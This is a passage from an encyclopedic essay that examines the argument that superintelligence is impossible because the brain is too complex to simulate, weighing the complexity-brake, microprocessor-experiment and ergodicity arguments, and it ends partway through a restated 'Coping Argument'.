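# The argument that superintelligence is impossible because the brain is too complex to simulate

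## What the argument claims

Supporters of the argument from brain complexity hold that the human brain is too intricate for anyone to model or rebuild in electronics. They conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) will never match human intelligence, which would rule out superintelligence, meaning a system that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Much of the literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, so an argument that rules out AGI normally rules out superintelligence too. Some authors, but not all, count consciousness as part of AGI. An argument that machines cannot be conscious would rule out AGI in that sense, but not a machine that outperforms everyone without being conscious.

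### Brains, networks and models

Neurons are the nerve cells that carry the brain's electrical signals. A neuron receives input on branches called dendrites. When the input is strong enough, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets the next neuron at a junction called a synapse, where the spike usually triggers a release of chemicals that cross a tiny gap and make that neuron more or less likely to fire. Activity and experience also cause lasting changes in synapses and neurons, called plasticity. Much of learning consists of these changes. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out that neural pathways grow stronger with use and weaker without it.

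A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* puts the number of synapses at 100 trillion (10^14), while Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* gives an upper figure of a quadrillion (10^15). That is between one thousand and twelve thousand synapses per neuron. Besides these numbers, sceptics point out that neurons differ in shape, chemistry and behaviour, and that some of the chemicals they release spread widely and alter how whole regions respond over seconds or minutes.

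An artificial neural network borrows a little of this. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch that is either on or off, and showed that networks of such switches could perform simple logical calculations. In a modern network each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and applies a simple function *f* to the total:

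$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The weights are the connection strengths, roughly analogous to synaptic strengths in a brain. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error across a large body of data. The likeness to biology does not go much further. The units are arithmetic on a chip, without chemistry or living cells, and the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio told Quanta Magazine that they are "caricatures of biological neurons". A network that translates French has learned patterns in text and, despite its name, does not model anyone's brain.

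A brain simulation is a computer model of brain processes at any level of detail. It might represent the voltage in one cell or the average activity of a whole region. The most ambitious kind, whole brain emulation, would model one entire brain in enough detail to reproduce its internal workings as well as its behaviour. This would require a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. It would also require much information that a connectome leaves out, such as how strongly each synapse acts.

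*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes the two terms more sharply. It uses "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce the causes inside it, and "emulation" for one that matches the outputs because the same causes are at work. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

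Even what counts as a "whole" brain is a matter of convention. Zanichelli and colleagues require a model to include at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it represents, while the online edition, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The online edition puts the roundworm *C. elegans* at about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly at about 140,000 and a mouse at about 70 million, which is less than a thousandth of the human figure.

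### Two premises

In its barest form the argument runs:

1. *Simulation premise.* No computer model can simulate the human brain well enough to reproduce its intelligence.
2. *Necessity premise.* A machine could match or surpass human intelligence only by simulating the brain.
3. *Conclusion.* No machine can match or surpass human intelligence, so superintelligence is impossible.

The logic is sound. If matching people requires a brain simulation, and a good enough brain simulation is out of reach, then matching people is out of reach. All the disagreement is therefore about the premises, and the conclusion needs both of them. Suppose the simulation premise is true and the necessity premise false: the brain might defeat every attempt to model it, and a machine of some quite different design might outthink us anyway. Suppose instead that only the necessity premise is true. Superintelligence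 would then have to wait for a brain simulation, which might arrive. (Refuting a premise does not show that superintelligence is possible, either. It takes away one reason for thinking it impossible.)

People often go straight from the simulation premise to the conclusion. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, states the premise bluntly in Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013): "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." He also dismisses the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human control, as "a bunch of hot air". This follows from his claim about brains only if the necessity premise also holds. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, are more careful and list both premises in numbered steps: the only way to engineer a machine of human-level intelligence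 is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, and no such emulation can exist. Critics who reply that aeroplanes do not flap their wings are disputing only the necessity premise.

In the simulation premise, "well enough" means well enough to reproduce the brain's intelligence. Neuroscientists routinely simulate some brain processes, and the premise does not dispute this. A crude model that reasoned as well as its donor would refute the premise, even if it had lost all of the donor's memories. A proof that exact emulation is impossible would not establish the premise, because an inexact model might also be intelligent.

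### What "too complex" can mean

The same phrase covers several different obstacles, and the weather is a good way to tell them apart.

People can simulate a system that is too complex for them to understand as a whole. No meteorologist can hold an entire storm in mind, but forecasters can simulate one using only the rules by which neighbouring parcels of air exchange heat, moisture and momentum. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon applies this idea to brains in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), which holds that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. But forecasters do understand how the parcels behave, and how well anyone understands the corresponding parts of a brain is a separate question.

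A system may also require too much computation to simulate. Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid. Halving the spacing in all three directions gives eight times as many cells, and the program must usually take time steps half as long, so the computation grows about sixteenfold. Following each of the atmosphere's roughly 10^44 molecules is a well-defined task, but no conceivable machine could do it. Forecasters don't need to, because most molecular detail averages out into temperature, pressure and wind. One of the main points in dispute is whether the molecular detail inside a neuron averages out in the same way. Some calculations require so much computation that they are close to physically impossible. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, gives the example of one that would need a computer the size of a planet, running on all the sun's energy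 for a billion years.

Finally, a system may be impossible to model even in principle. The closest example in meteorology is the long-range forecast. Small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow until, after about two weeks, a detailed forecast is of little use, and a faster computer will not make it possible to predict whether it will rain in Vienna on a given afternoon next year. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a much broader claim of this type. They argue that nobody can obtain adequate equations, parameters and starting conditions for a complex system, and they count inanimate nature, and therefore the weather, among such systems. They state that their claim does not concern computing speed or hardware.

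But the comparison with weather can also count against the argument. A model that cannot forecast next year's actual weather can still generate a realistic year, with plausible storms in the right seasons. Similarly, a builder of intelligent machines might need only a system that thinks as well as a person, whether or not it predicts what any given person will think next. Much of the mathematical dispute is about whether that is enough.

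### Never, not soon, or not like us

Authors who stress the brain's complexity do not all reach the same conclusion.

Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, argue that superintelligence is "not possible", by which they mean "not ever". They say the same of machines with the general cognitive performance of a crow. They distinguish technical impossibility (today's technology cannot do it), physical impossibility (the laws of physics forbid it) and mathematical impossibility (no solution exists, for reasons that better data, hardware or brains could not change). They chiefly claim mathematical impossibility, which they liken to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine.

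In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves allow that a singularity might eventually occur but expect it to take a very long time. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted one by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reason that the necessary software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. On that reading, the article forecasts that every route will be slow and does not depend on the necessity premise.

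Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that human-like AGI, which she defines as including consciousness and understanding, is not feasible on digital hardware. Her argument concerns medium independence, the property of a process that can run in different physical materials without changing what it does. Morse code has this property because only the difference between short and long matters, so a lamp, a buzzer or pencil marks can carry the same message. Chirimuuta doubts that the brain's abilities can be transferred to digital hardware in any practical way. She expressly leaves open the possibility of an "alien" kind of information processing that people may wish to call intelligence.

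Only the first of these positions amounts to the claim that superintelligence is impossible. An alien intelligence that beat the best humans at nearly every intellectual task would meet the definition of superintelligence, and something that takes "a very long time" can still happen. Citing Allen or Chirimuuta for the claim that superintelligence can never exist overstates their positions.

### What could count as evidence

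The simulation premise depends heavily on how much biological detail a model can leave out, which Zanichelli and colleagues call "a strictly empirical question". Experiments on single neurons help answer it by showing how much of a cell's behaviour a simple model captures. Attempts to model the complete nervous systems of small animals also help, provided the models are tested on whether they predict recordings their builders did not use and respond as the animal does when researchers switch chosen neurons on or off. Success with a worm would count against the idea that nervous systems as such resist modelling. It would be much weaker evidence about the resources needed to model 86 billion neurons, for which measurements of speed and energy use are more relevant. Repeated failure would support the claim that brain simulation is not coming soon, but could not by itself show that it is impossible.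 That would require an argument from mathematics or physics that no future technique could get round.

Neuroscience alone cannot settle the necessity premise. A machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, built without simulating a brain, would refute it. Systems with only part of that range are harder to weigh as evidence, and people disagree about whether high test scores reflect general ability or familiarity with the test. Doubts about the scores do not prove the sceptics right, as Landgrebe and Smith themselves acknowledge, because a faulty test cannot establish whether an ability is present or absent. Examples from evolution and engineering, especially flight, can show that different mechanisms sometimes perform the same function, but not that this is true of intelligence. To support the premise, a sceptic would have to identify something that general intelligence requires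 and that only a simulated brain could supply. The fact that every known example of human-level intelligence came with a human brain would not be enough, since it shows that one route exists without ruling out others.

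## Whether the brain must be understood first

People have studied the brain for centuries and still cannot explain how it thinks. Some sceptics take this as evidence that nobody will build a machine to match the brain, at least for a very long time. They assume that neuroscience will keep advancing slowly and that engineers must wait for it.

### The complexity brake

Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045 rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each improvement in a technology speeds up the next. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his forecast that the 21st century would bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" at the rate of its early years. Allen and Greaves replied in MIT Technology Review in October 2011 that faster computers would not be enough, because a machine also needs software, which nobody could write without "a scientifically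 deep understanding of cognition".

Allen and Greaves expected understanding of the brain to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, and they find new things to explain with each answer. Allen and Greaves added that big conceptual breakthroughs arrive unpredictably and sometimes force scientists to reopen questions they had thought closed. They contrasted the brain, where evolution and the environment have refined every circuit individually, with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays.

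Later neuroscience offers examples of the brake. According to The Scientist's *Advancing Techniques Reveal the Brain's Impressive Diversity*, biologists have found a great deal of genetic variation between neurons in the same brain, which they had long assumed all carry the same genome. UHN's *Snowflakes All the Way Down* (2021) describes a similar surprise in living human tissue, where researchers found remarkably high diversity among pyramidal neurons, one of the most common cell types in the brain's outer layer. But finding more differences between cells doesn't necessarily mean that a builder has more to reproduce. Some of the variation may matter a great deal to thought and some hardly at all, and these findings alone don't show which.

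The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, sees the same pattern in cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that a good theory can release the brake, as Newton's did for a world that had seemed hopelessly complex. Another replied that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody knew was there. Such disagreements are hard to settle without a measure of progress. AI Impacts' main criticism of Allen and Greaves is that they describe progress as slow and the distance as great, but give no figures for judging whether 2045 is too soon.

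They also did not think the brake would last for ever. They wrote that the brain is "a finite set of neurons" and obeys physical principles, so the steady increase in complexity must one day end.

### Kurzweil's reply: the recipe is short

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book whose title he was mocking, and had cited only a 2001 essay. One of the book's arguments addresses the claim that evolution shaped every circuit individually. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, a web page that reprints part of the book, gives Kurzweil's estimate that the human genome holds about 30 to 100 million bytes of design information.

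That is far too little to specify a brain connection by connection. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list giving the target of each of 100 trillion synapses would need

$$10^{14} \times \log_2(8.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

which is millions of times what the genome holds. Genes must therefore supply general rules for growing and wiring neurons, and cells must apply those rules over and over. Kurzweil concludes that the brain's design is simple enough for people to work out.

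The arithmetic rules out a genome that specifies each circuit separately. It doesn't account for experience, which shapes much of an adult brain's wiring, though a machine could also learn from experience. The greater weakness is in the argument's last step, because a short set of instructions can still be extremely hard to work out from what it produces. Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, had an example of this running in Manchester in 1950.

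### Turing's program and "Turing's Wager"

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) defends the possibility of thinking machines against several objections. One of them, which he calls the argument from informality of behaviour, starts from the claim that no set of rules can cover every situation a person might face. A driver may know to stop at red and go at green, but not what to do if both lights come on together. According to the objection, machines follow rules and people have no complete set of rules, so people cannot be machines.

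Turing agreed that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation. But he replied that the objection confuses rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, with laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature applied to the body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person might have no complete rules of conduct and still be governed entirely by laws of behaviour. If scientists failed to find those laws, that would not show there were none.

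Turing offered the program as proof of this last point. It used only 1,000 units of the Manchester computer's storage and, when given a sixteen-figure number, answered with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict its reply to a number not yet tried, and he suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for the attempt. The program obeyed exact rules, as every program does, yet an observer could study its replies for a lifetime and see no sign of them, and the same could be true of people.

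Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, use Turing's program to argue that brain science is difficult. They describe it as a bet that an investigator would need at least a thousand years to work out the program's calculations. They argue that a full mathematical description of the brain must take even longer, because the brain's calculations are far more complicated. Turing's paper contains no bet, and he did not use the program to argue that modelling the brain would take too long. Thwaites and colleagues close with his remark that we know of no circumstances in which we could say "We have searched enough." In Turing's paper, the quotation continues, "There are no such laws." He was warning people not to conclude from a failed search that the mind follows no laws.

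The later argument, which is mainly a count of possibilities, could still be sound. If each of the program's 1,000 units held just one binary digit, there would be 2^1000, or about 10^301, ways to fill them, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Thwaites and colleagues acknowledge that, since 1950, researchers have become able to take measurements inside the brain, which rules out many candidate equations, and that supercomputers can now test thousands of candidates a second. But they doubt that either advance will be enough, because somebody still has to think of equations for processes such as face recognition, and few people have proposed any.

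A count like this is a poor measure of difficulty unless the searcher has to try the possibilities blindly. A combination lock with sixteen dials has ten thousand trillion settings, but a locksmith who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 160 tries. Turing evidently believed that his program gave no such feedback. Brain research does provide some, because a researcher can study vision without first explaining language, and can check a partial theory of vision against recordings. It is unclear how much this shortens the search. Thwaites and colleagues themselves conclude that modelling the brain is time-consuming but not impossible, and advise neuroscientists to work on narrower problems for now.

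### Copying without understanding

All of this assumes that someone must work out the brain's rules before building anything. Cannon thinks scanning can replace that understanding. He notes that the resolution of brain scans has been improving exponentially. If that continues, he expects simulations of human brains this century, unless experts have underestimated the necessary detail by many orders of magnitude.

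Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. Cannon accepts that a scan must capture activity as well as structure, and sees no reason why scanners should not improve at both. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which he cites, is not a strong example, because it tracks changes in blood oxygen and a single measurement typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

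In December 2011, two months after the complexity brake argument appeared in print, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* that tools from molecular biology might improve even faster than computer speeds had. He expected the bottleneck in brain research to shift "from obtaining data to interpreting it". Kording and a colleague later found a way to study what neuroscientists would do with perfect data.

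### The microprocessor experiment

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502, from the era of the Apple I and the early Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casing of several of these chips, photographed the silicon and traced 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and their connections. From this map, the chip's equivalent of a connectome, that team wrote a simulator accurate enough to run the original games.

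Jonas and Kording treated three of those games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of an animal. They could record the state of every transistor and wire at every moment, which no one can do with a brain. They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and moves on to the next instruction. They tested whether the methods would lead an investigator towards that account.

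Jonas and Kording first disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Neurologists have long used the same approach, inferring what a brain region does from what people lose when it is injured. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors were each essential to just one game. These transistors do basic jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, so an investigator who concluded that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong* would be wrong.

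Physiologists also characterise a neuron by what makes it fire. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and found a few transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A neuron that behaved this way would look like a brightness detector. None of the five transistors they presented as examples was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness.

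Measurements of larger areas were little more informative. Averaging the activity across parts of the chip, much as an electrode does in brain tissue, produced rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of whether activity in one part helps to predict later activity in another (Granger causality) correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps results of its arithmetic, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's equally real influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but identifying them is far from explaining how it computes.

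Even with the complete wiring diagram, an algorithm that sorted the chip's transistors by their connections found several distinct types, although the chip has only one physical kind.

The data were complete, so a shortage of data cannot explain these failures. In this respect the experiment supports Allen and Greaves's view that neuroscientists could record everything and still not understand the recordings. Jonas and Kording point out that the chip should be easier to understand than a brain. It behaves the same way every time and has a few thousand parts, all alike, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a good deal of randomness.

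Jonas and Kording also caution that some of the methods may be more informative on brains than on a chip, because brains evolved, work in parallel and may be divided more cleanly into specialised regions. The games were also a poor test, because each exercises many functions at once. If the chip had repeated a single sum, the damage tests might have shown which transistors do addition. An investigator who suspected that the chip contained adding circuits could have looked for them. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, though not by "the approaches they are currently taking". Their results show the limits of tools that were already classic in 2017, and better theories or experiments might overcome those limits.

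The simulator is the part of the work most relevant to the simulation premise. It ran the games, although at about a thousandth of the real chip's speed. Its makers needed to know the wiring and the rule by which a transistor switches, but not how *Donkey Kong* works. For a chip, this bears out Cannon's claim that people can copy a system from its parts without understanding the whole.

It also shows a requirement he leaves out. Copying a brain doesn't require understanding thought, but it does require understanding cells and synapses. The simulator's makers knew exactly how a transistor behaves. No one knows this about neurons, which Jonas and Kording call "vastly more complex". When they wrote, there was also no technique for measuring the properties of every synapse while mapping the connections.

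### Training instead of explaining

In the same 1950 paper, Turing described another way to build something without understanding it, one that doesn't involve a brain. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in typed conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty programmers would need fifty years to fill that storage by hand, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He suggested instead building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and he expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

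Engineers now build artificial neural networks in roughly this way. Training finds weights that work, and no one has to know what any particular weight is for. By 2017 researchers had learned something about how networks recognise images, but Jonas and Kording described more complex networks as "completely opaque". They took this as a sign that the brain, too, may be hard to understand. But the networks worked anyway, which is more encouraging for engineers.

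Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong if they meant that software cannot display an ability until people have a deep theory of it. A program can translate French without its makers having a theory of translation. They might answer that superintelligence is different, because training will produce one skill after another without the skills ever adding up to general intelligence. That is a real possibility, but it needs a separate argument that identifies something training cannot supply, and slow progress in neuroscience is not such an argument.

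According to AI Impacts' summary, "The Singularity Isn't Near" argues that the complexity brake also slows research on AI built from scratch, and that the field showed no sign of exponential improvement. That was a defensible reading in 2011, but the performance of AI systems since then has made it outdated.

A more defensible version of their point is that builders always need to understand something. The engineers who train a network know a great deal about optimisation and computer hardware, and human-level intelligence may require a way of learning that no one has yet discovered. But researchers could fill such a gap in the theory of learning without fully understanding the brain.

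### What forecasters now expect

The 2045 date that Allen and Greaves disputed has not arrived yet. Current forecasts show how informed opinion has moved, but they cannot show who was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions) gave an 80% probability that this will happen this century and, assuming it does, named 2047. The median expert gave a similar probability and named 2050. Together, the superforecasters' two figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The panel's dates are closer to Allen and Greaves's than to Kurzweil's, but its forecasts give little support to the view that it will never happen.

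The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, concerns a lesser milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. One forecaster at the project had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and a colleague had made a similar change. A later update moved the dates only slightly earlier.

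Forecasters have also changed direction on when AGI will arrive. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks individual predictions and shows that only one person in its sample moved to an earlier date in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the sample who changed their prediction moved it earlier. Forecasts that change this much within months are a weak guide to events decades away.

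Expertise may not help much with forecasting either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 people had made in 2022. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

The AI Futures Project originally based its prediction of when programming would be automated on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. That measure does not include progress in neuroscience. Anyone who relies on it to make a forecast assumes that engineers don't need to wait for an explanation of the brain, so the forecast is not independent evidence for that assumption.

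## Mathematical arguments that human intelligence cannot be modelled or learned

Some sceptics argue that the obstacle is mathematical, so more time for neuroscience would not remove it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that neither writing down equations nor training a network on data can produce an adequate model of the brain. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that even with perfect data, learning to behave like a person would take an unmanageable amount of computation.

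### From conversation to complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made an early version of the modelling argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that a machine must be able to hold an open-ended conversation to count as AGI, and that no mathematical model can produce one. In their view, conversations lack the Markov property, meaning that what comes next depends on how a conversation reached its present state and not only on that state. They also argued that human dialogue varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine, and that recordings lack much of the speakers' meaning because it is left unstated.

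A program can handle the missing Markov property by taking the whole conversation so far as its input, as language models do. The claim about data has held up less well. In their 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith called it "impossible to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport (2023) remarked in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that ChatGPT arguably gave such responses already, although he thought it did not understand them. Landgrebe and Smith deny that chatbots take part in conversations at all.

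The book, which reached a second edition in 2025, extends the argument from dialogue to the whole brain. Landgrebe and Smith contrast "logic systems", such as engineered devices, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, with "complex systems", which people can model only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), sets out the seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems:

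- The system evolves. Its boundary shifts, and new types of element can appear.
- Its elements interact in ways that depend on what they are. Molecules in a cell play many different roles, whereas mass and velocity are enough to describe the interactions in a Newtonian system.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it at once ("force overlay").
- It is non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages are a poor guide to what it will do.
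- An outside source of energy drives it and keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- The line between the system and its environment keeps changing.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state can grow into large ones.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain has all seven properties. They say that nobody can obtain a model of such a system that is both "adequate", meaning accurate enough that its errors do not matter for its purpose, and "synoptic", meaning that someone could use it to build or emulate the system.

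A chaotic system can still be modelled adequately. Three bodies moving under one another's gravity can behave chaotically, and in general no known formula gives their exact paths. Yet, as Simon points out, NASA's engineers could approximate the paths closely enough to bring samples home from one asteroid and knock another off course.

Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, objects that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. On that definition, anyone who called the brain a complex system would be assuming the conclusion. The list of seven features avoids this circularity, but Landgrebe and Smith must still show that a system with those features cannot be modelled predictively. In their October 2026 paper, they base the formal part of the case on ergodicity.

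### Ergodicity and a losing bet

A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if following one example of it for a long time gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. A thousand people who each roll a die once will average about 3.5, and so will one person who rolls it a thousand times. Landgrebe and Smith give a condition equivalent to

$$\langle X \rangle = \lim_{\tau \to \infty} \frac{\int_0^{\tau} X(t)\,dt}{\tau}.$$

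The left side is the expected value of *X*, its average over all possible paths, and the right side is its average over time along a single path. Their example is a bottle of water at rest. Over time each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so the molecules' histories are statistically equivalent. They say this stops being true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

In a non-ergodic process the two averages differ, or the average over time never settles down at all. Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average growth factor for one round is

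$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05,$$

which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a gambler who keeps playing will get about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Growth per round along a single path is therefore

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949,$$

a loss of about 5% a round.

Two rounds show how both figures can be right. Four players who start with $100 and get the four possible sequences end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average has risen to $110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,000, while a player with fifty heads and fifty tails has 52 cents. About six players in seven will have lost money, and a few very lucky ones account for the high average.

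The example shows that a population average can badly mislead someone about an individual's future, but not that non-ergodic processes are hard to model. This bet can be simulated in a few lines of code, and the typical player's outcome can be found by averaging the logarithm of the growth factor instead of the factor itself. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and say that the simple case does not carry over to real complex systems because they lack its regularity. Non-ergodicity alone is therefore not enough for their argument, which also requires the claim that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns for a model to use.

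### The step to machine learning

They look for support in the theory behind machine learning. An engineer trains a network *f* by adjusting it to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the desired output, and ℓ measures how far the network's answer is from *y*. The engineer uses this figure to estimate the network's error on cases that were not in its training data. The estimate is reliable only if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples, just as an election poll is reliable only if it samples people who can vote in that election.

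Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings keep changing, so the situations a machine faces in use will always come from a different distribution than its training data. A low training error therefore does not guarantee good performance later. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample the behaviour that human intelligence generates, so nobody can train a machine to reproduce it.

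The conclusion is stronger than the reasoning supports, because a system that isn't guaranteed to work may still work. How much a change in distribution matters depends on what changes. A child who has learned to add two-digit numbers can go on to add ten-digit numbers, because the rule still works. In Peters's bet, a gambler's wealth reaches values never seen before, but the coin and the two multipliers stay the same, so someone who learned them from the first hundred rounds could use them in the next hundred.

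People, too, learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can nevertheless respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. A machine might be able to do the same if the brain does it by picking out regularities that persist. The brain may instead use a method that no machine could share, but the statistics of learning do not show what that method is.

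They do predict that machines will fail constantly renewed tests whose material is missing from the machines' training data. They also dispute the scores that developers now report. Experiments can test both claims.

### When knowing the physics is not enough

Many people doubt this line of argument because brains are physical and computers can simulate physics. Some critics also cite the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough artificial neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith answer that these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training on finite data will find them. They add that the theorems apply to a fixed function, and that intelligent behaviour may not be one. Simon thinks Landgrebe and Smith undervalue such a general result, but the theorems do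 not show whether engineers will find the right weights.

A deeper version of the objection starts from the Church-Turing thesis of 1936. According to this thesis, a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a counterpart for physics, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch showed that ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, and described a universal quantum computer that could.

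The objection then runs as follows. The brain is a finite physical system. In quantum mechanics an isolated system changes over a time *t* according to the operator

$$U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar},$$

where *H*, the Hamiltonian, represents the energies and interactions of all its particles, and ħ is a constant of nature. A quantum computer could apply this operator to the brain's present state and work out its later states to any desired precision. So nothing in principle prevents a simulation.

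Landgrebe and Smith, who are strict materialists, reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Their main point is that a simulation requires the Hamiltonian and the starting state. For a brain, these must cover about 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They claim that nobody can come to know the dynamics of such a system, though they write, "We do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known."

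This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Deutsch's principle shows that engineers will one day simulate a brain, because engineers cannot run a simulation without the equations and data it needs. But the answer also changes the kind of impossibility being claimed. If the equations would be computable once known, the obstacle is the difficulty of measuring and theorising, and Landgrebe and Smith need to show that this difficulty is permanent. The figure of 10^26 particles shows this only if a simulation of thought, unlike one of the weather, has to follow every particle.

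Their last reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict the open world around it. That is true, but the original brain does not predict the open world either. A simulation that received the same kinds of input and responded as well as the original brain would have human intelligence.

### Coping without mastery

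Simon restates the book's reasoning as two arguments. Both aim to show that the brain is not a computer, by which he means that no computations carried out by the brain could explain human-level intelligence. He calls one the Coping Argument:

1. Nobody can adequately model certain complex systems on a computer.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If the brain is a computer, people can cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems.
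4. Therefore the brain is not a computer.

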